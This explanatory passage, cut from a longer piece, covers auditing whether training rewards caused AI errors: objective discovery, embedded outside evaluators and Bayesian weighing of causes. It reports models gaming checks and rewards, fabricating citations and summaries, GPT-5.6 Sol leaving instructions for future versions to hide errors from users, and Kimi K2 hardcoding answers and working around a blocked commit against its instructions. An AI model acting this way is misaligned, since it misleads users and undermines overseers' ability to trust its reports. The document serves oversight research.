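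It also works only within a single prompt. If the developer had added 5 points to every reply about empty files, the odds would have changed in the same way. Real training also uses the same weights for many prompts and may include other data, and either could change the odds of a reply without a reward for that reply.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes Obj-Disco, a method that uses the whole series of checkpoints to try to express a reward as a weighted list of plain-language objectives, such as "increase response length". It starts by finding prompts on which the objectives discovered so far predict the reward badly. A language model reads the answers that successive checkpoints gave to those prompts and suggests what changed. The method picks the suggestion that most improves the prediction, and keeps it if AI judges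 can apply the description consistently and the scores follow a smooth trend over training. It then repeats the process on the part of the reward that is still unexplained.

In the main experiments, models trained on the recovered objectives earned more than 90% of the original reward earned by models trained on it directly. This is a good result, but different rewards can lead to similar scores, so it doesn't prove that the recovered objectives are right. In one test, people saw an answer from the original model and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, which is better than the 25% expected by chance but far from a close match.

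Chen and colleagues also applied Obj-Disco to a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one trial, it found that the reward favoured more specific advice, longer answers and greater "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". It reported a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials. When the researchers asked a language model to suggest objectives from a random sample of answers, it found no misaligned objectives in any trial. Using a fixed list of 15 objectives they had written in advance, they found one in 44.1% of trials.

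Obj-Disco missed the problem in about 41% of trials, so a single run that finds nothing wrong is weak reassurance. At that rate, three independent runs would all miss it about 7% of the time. Intermediate checkpoints seem to help. The full method found the misaligned objective in three of four trials, while a version that compared only the first and last checkpoints found it in one of four, though these samples are very small.

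An outsider usually can't use the method on a commercial model. The method requires the full sequence of checkpoints, as well as the reward's own scores to identify which changes remain unexplained. It would be more useful to someone working inside a company, who has the scores but doesn't know what a complicated reward model has learned to reward.

An auditor who has only the model's behaviour as evidence is in the same position as the researcher who inferred poor incentives from long use of Claude models. The errors can make a training explanation plausible, and changing the prompt can rule out some immediate causes, but the auditor should describe any claim that a particular reward caused the errors as a guess.

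### Access for outside evaluators in late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before a model's public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues for "training-run assessments", in which an outside group examines intermediate checkpoints, training samples, reward signals, fine-tuning data and the developer's response to warning signs. It wants these assessments mainly to detect scheming, but an incentive audit needs almost the same records.

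Some warning signs may appear only in the training records. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports an earlier OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions of itself to hide errors from the user. Someone who tested only the released model might have seen unreported errors but no sign of where the concealment came from.

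In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They don't have access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted content.

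Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological risks, is in this tier.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive. The list includes checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on the evaluation. Transluce, which had to study o3 through its replies, will now examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations for gaps. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

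Apollo's assessment comes closest to an incentive audit. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, and the first claim they will assess is that "training did not incentivize subversion". One of Apollo's two planned reports will cover training incentives. UA.News reports that the team will see reinforcement learning runs with rewards and whatever reasoning is available, and can send prompts to intermediate checkpoints. With this access, Apollo could test all four links between a reward and a behaviour.

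But the agreement restricts the work to particular claims, models and periods. Subversion means covertly working against the developer's intentions, and inventing a summary of an empty file may not qualify. A finding that training did not reward subversion would therefore not show whether training rewarded guessing, confident wording or reports that omit unfinished work.

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using checkpoints, samples from training and the company's monitoring records. It can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, so it may be freer to investigate an unexpected pattern of errors.

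Many safety researchers consider the arrangement much narrower than what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. This matters for an incentive audit because reward code can show what earned points, but the reason somebody changed it may exist only in a conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and calls the partners credible, but agrees that the arrangement falls short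 of Altman's pledge.

The publication rules affect how much weight an outsider can give the reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

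A finding that Apollo has checked against the rewards should count for more than a developer's own statement. A finding that rests only on OpenAI's confirmation is still the developer's statement, even when it appears in an independent report. An auditor who uses such a report should therefore record which model and training run it covers and what evidence the company redacted.

These arrangements are voluntary, but the European Commission also has legal powers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimise for, and to give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand further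 information and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These evaluations may include access to source code.

A private auditor can't require a provider to disclose what it designed its model to optimise for, though this is close to the central question of an incentive audit. The Commission has to protect trade secrets in the information it receives, and the public summary of training content that the Act requires covers data, not rewards. An outsider who suspects that a reward caused a pattern of errors can send the evidence to the AI Office, which could then ask the provider for the records.

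## Weighing the possible causes: a worked case

An auditor often has a training record that points towards one cause and test results that fit several. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them. In odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of one cause against another are the first cause's probability divided by the second's. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5, the odds are 0.4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first cause is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. Evidence that is equally likely under both has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

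### The calculation with open records

Suppose a model invents a summary of an empty file, and training records show that the grader for similar tasks checked only the format. The model may have filled a gap in its information, misread the request as requiring a paragraph for every file, or gamed the format check. Before running any tests, the auditor gives these causes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability for gaming already accounts for the format-only grading and would otherwise be lower. All the probabilities in this case are illustrative.

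The auditor then tells the model that someone will compare each summary with its source, and invented summaries become much rarer. If the model was gaming the check, this result has a probability of 0.7, because an invented summary would no longer pass, though the model might treat the warning as false. If it was filling a gap, the probability is 0.2, since it would usually keep inventing summaries but might look at the file again. If it misread the request, the probability is 0.1, because the warning doesn't permit the model to leave a summary out.

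| Cause | Probability before the test | Probability of the result under this cause | Product | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 37% |
| Misreading | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 11% |
| Gaming the check | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 52% |

The products add up to 0.27, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The prior odds of gaming against gap-filling are 0.4, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 3.5 (0.7/0.2) gives posterior odds of 1.4. Gaming is now the most likely of the three causes, but there is a 48% chance that the cause was one of the other two.

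The 0.2 for gap-filling is probably the least certain number, because a warning can make a careless model more careful. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an example. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would improve another model's mathematics, and it often hardcoded the validation problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of hardcoding. The researchers attributed the behaviour to poor judgement, not reward hacking. If the warning about empty files worked similarly, the likelihood under gap-filling might be 0.4, and the probability of gaming would be 38%.

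*What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that forensic scientists should estimate likelihood ratios from data and report their precision, rather than rely on personal judgement. An auditor could do this by training small models to game a format check and giving them the same warning. If 14 out of 20 stopped inventing summaries, the estimated probability of stopping would be 0.7, with a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.85. With the other figures unchanged, the probability of gaming would be between 43% and 57%. The real uncertainty is larger because the small models might react differently from the one under investigation.

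### The same case with closed records

Without the records, the auditor doesn't know how the developer graded summaries. The starting probability of gaming might be 0.05 if the grader compared summaries with their sources, or 0.4 if training was full of loose format checks. The table shows how the same test result would update each of these figures and the original 0.2, with gap-filling and misreading kept in the same proportion to each other.

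| Gaming before the test | Filling a gap, after | Misreading, after | Gaming, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 6% | 74% |

The probability of gaming now ranges from 18% to 74%. This range comes entirely from uncertainty about how training worked, so repeating the same test would not narrow it. Two auditors could agree about the test and still disagree about the most likely cause, because gaming becomes more likely than gap-filling only when its starting probability is above about 15%. The auditor can conclude only that the result makes gaming more likely than before, which is true in every row.

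Seeing the grader would narrow the range most, because the auditor would then know which row applies. If the developer refuses, the best substitute is a test whose result would be very unlikely unless the model was gaming. The auditor could use the reversed check described earlier, which changes only whether the script counts summaries or looks for reports of empty files. Suppose the chance that invented summaries depend on which check the script runs is 0.6 if the model is gaming and 0.05 otherwise. If they do, the probability of gaming rises to between 73% and 97%.

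If they don't, the range is 9% to 55%, which is much less decisive. This outcome is quite likely even if the model games checks, because every prompt in the test includes an instruction to report empty files, and a similar instruction almost eliminated invented summaries in the experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises giving little weight to a failed prediction unless there is strong reason, such as a positive control, to think the test would have worked. In one of its examples, Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a change to a code library, but existing errors blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, it found a workaround that broke its instructions. The researchers predicted that if the model knew its user would object, it would then choose a narrow review that missed the workaround. It never chose the narrow review more often after cheating,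 but it might have found the test confusing or realised it was a test. The researchers concluded that the model was avoiding effort, but they had no substantial evidence that it knew it was going against the user's wishes.

### How the calculation goes wrong

An auditor can mistakenly count the reward record twice. Suppose the auditor would certainly find format-only grading if the model was gaming the check, and would find it a third of the time otherwise. Finding it then triples the odds of gaming, which in the open-records case raised the probability from about 8% to 20%. An auditor who starts from 20% and counts the record again triples the odds a second time, and reports a final probability of 76% instead of 52%. This mistake is easy to make when one person sets the starting figures and another writes up the records. Noting which records each starting figure already includes should prevent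 it.

The tripling also holds only if the auditor chose which grader to examine before seeing what it rewarded. The evidence is much weaker if the auditor starts from the error and reads through the graders until one seems to explain it. If each of five graders independently has a one-in-three chance of favouring the error by coincidence, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Finding one then multiplies the odds of gaming by only about 1.15, and the final probability is 29%.

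Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, guarded against this by registering the predictions and analyses before querying any model. The study asked open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine, using versions saved before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be larger where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. If Naboulsi had formed the hypothesis after seeing the results, it would have been easy to report only the rise.

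Treating related tests as independent can make weak evidence look almost conclusive. Suppose the auditor words the warning in three ways and invented summaries become rarer each time. Multiplying the results as if they were independent raises the probability of gaming to 81% after two tests and 94% after three. But if the three wordings were bound to produce the same result, the second and third tests add nothing and the probability should stay at 52%. The correct figure is probably in between. All three warnings share the weakness that they might make a careless model look at the file again.

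*Model Incrimination*, which also covers the Kimi K2 case, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence because nobody can check a model's true motive directly. The experiments need to have different weaknesses. For the empty file, the auditor could remove the grading script and all mention of checking, then see whether the model still invents a summary. This test contains no warning, so its result can't be due to a warning making the model more careful.

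The calculation also can't raise the probability of a cause that isn't on the list. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. In one, someone had inserted false, defamatory claims about Anthropic into web search results, and Claude Opus 4.5 made up different results. Anthropic investigated and found that the model had taken the claims for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model), which it had been trained to ignore. An auditor who considered only gap-filling, misreading and gaming would have missed this cause.

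In another of the ten cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles or as simulations without consequences, which suggests a fourth cause for the invented summary. Suppose the auditor gives this cause a starting probability of 0.15 and reduces the others in proportion. A warning about comparison might make the task seem real, so this cause could give the drop in invented summaries a probability of 0.6. The probability of gaming then falls from 52% to 37%, and the probability of the new cause is 28%.

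Finally, a reward that would favour an error did not necessarily cause it. The 52% is the probability that the model gamed the check in this response. It does not include the probability that a format-only reward taught the model to do so, which depends on the four links between a reward and an error. If the auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that this reward taught the gaming, if it did occur, then the probability that the model gamed the check because of this reward is 0.52 × 0.6, or about 31%.

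*Which Loopholes Get Found* reports that a small model often failed to learn an exploit even when its training rewarded it. The model was trained on maths problems, with AI judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening brace. Before this training, the researchers fine-tuned the model to write such answers occasionally. It learned to exploit a judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. This is probably because a worthless answer is often the only one that earns reward on a hard problem, so training reinforces it strongly.

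The researchers could predict which loophole the model would exploit first from each loophole's "exposure", which is how often the starting model produces the worthless answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 runs where the model exploited a loophole, it exploited the one with the highest exposure first. The loophole the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. An auditor with the grader and the starting checkpoint can measure both rates, which gives a better estimate of whether training would have taught the error than examining the grader alone.

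### Records that count against a cause

Some records make a cause less likely, such as records that training penalised guessing or that the developer closed known exploits. The weight of such a record depends on how much rarer the error is in models trained that way. If the grader compared every summary with its source throughout training, gaming might be a tenth as likely to produce an invented summary. The odds of gaming in the open-records case would then fall tenfold, and its probability would fall from 52% to about 10%.

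*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case where a record of the training reward would be useful evidence against guessing. When researchers rewarded Qwen-3-4B for saying "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions, its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. If most of those wrong answers were guesses, a record of this reward would cut the odds of guessing by about two-thirds. But the same approach failed on open-ended questions because the model said "I don't know" too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce it. For those questions, a record of the reward would be almost no evidence against guessing.

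The effect also depends on the model. *KARL* (2026) tested a method that rewards a model for abstaining when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The method reduced false answers by 38.6% in Llama 3.1 and by 20.3% in Qwen 2.5.

A record that training penalised guessing on other tasks, such as factual questions, is also weak evidence about summaries of files. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about time and found that the ability carried over poorly to other subjects.

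The timing of the penalty also matters. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that once training had reinforced a false answer, later checkpoints generally recalled it about as well as before. The models also became less likely to choose "None of the above". The researchers continued post-training without trying to correct the answers, so a penalty might have worked better. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a penalty introduced late in training removed habits from earlier stages.

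A record that the developer closed an exploit has similar limits. In four further runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, the researchers blocked one loophole with a rule, and the model exploited another. A better grader may not help if its criteria leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that graders using a written rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

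Even a clean record for the task doesn't rule out gaming. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models gamed simple environments they had never trained on. The behavior may come from training on other tasks, or from a general tendency to pursue whatever goal the prompt describes.

The most useful record includes measurements from before and after a fix. OpenAI writes in its GPT-5 system card that it took steps to reduce deception and then ran a monitor on conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. If gaming fell in the same proportion and the other causes stayed equally common, the odds of gaming would fall to 0.44 of their previous value, and its probability in the open-records case would fall from 52% to 32%. This estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways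 and the monitor makes mistakes. On OpenAI's validation set, about 19% of the monitor's flags were wrong, and it missed 16% of the deceptive conversations.

### What a written finding should contain

Forensic scientists have long reported uncertain evidence to people who must reach a decision. NIST, the US standards agency, summarises a European guideline that asks them to assess the value of their findings without giving an opinion on the competing explanations. An auditor usually has to discuss the explanations, but can still report the likelihood ratios separately from the starting probabilities. A reader who knows more about the training can then change the starting probabilities and redo the calculation.

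The table shows what a sound finding contains, with invented entries for the closed-records case.

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error pattern | In 62 of 100 runs, across ten wordings of the request, the model invented a summary of an empty file and didn't mention that the file was empty. |
| Records seen | The developer's system card, which mentions reinforcement learning but no particular reward. |
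| Records not seen | The grader, training samples, rewards and earlier checkpoints. |
| Rival causes | Filling a gap, misreading the request and gaming the check. The auditor did not assess any others. |
| Tests | With a warning that someone would compare summaries with their sources, the model invented one in 9 of 100 runs. The auditor used three wordings of the warning and counted them as one test. |
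| Likelihood ratios | The auditor judges this result to be 3.5 times as likely under gaming as under gap-filling, and 7 times as likely as under misreading. |
| Range of odds | The odds of gaming against the other two causes combined are between 0.23 and 2.9 (18% to 74%), for starting probabilities of 0.05 to 0.4. |
| What would change the conclusion | A grader that compared summaries with their sources would make gaming less likely. If invented summaries followed a reversed check, gaming would become more likely. |

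From these entries, the auditor could conclude that the test supports gaming more than gap-filling or misreading, but that gaming may not be the most likely cause. The auditor should also state that the finding does not show that a reward taught the model to invent summaries.

The wording of a finding needs as much care as its numbers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) calls its comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero "strong evidence" that reinforcement learning is associated with more reward hacking, while *EvalSafetyGap* treats the comparison as only suggestive about the effect of training. Both descriptions are reasonable because the first is about an association and the second is about a cause.

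Naboulsi is similarly careful about whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking. The study's strongest result came from changing only the prompt: asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in most of the base models, with a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. In a separate test, a preference model that judged only surface features of citations chose the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. A reward that counted sources without checking them would therefore have favoured the fabrications. Naboulsi still concludes "possibly, but not proven", because the post-trained models may just have been following the instruction to cite sources. Proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training, Naboulsi adds.
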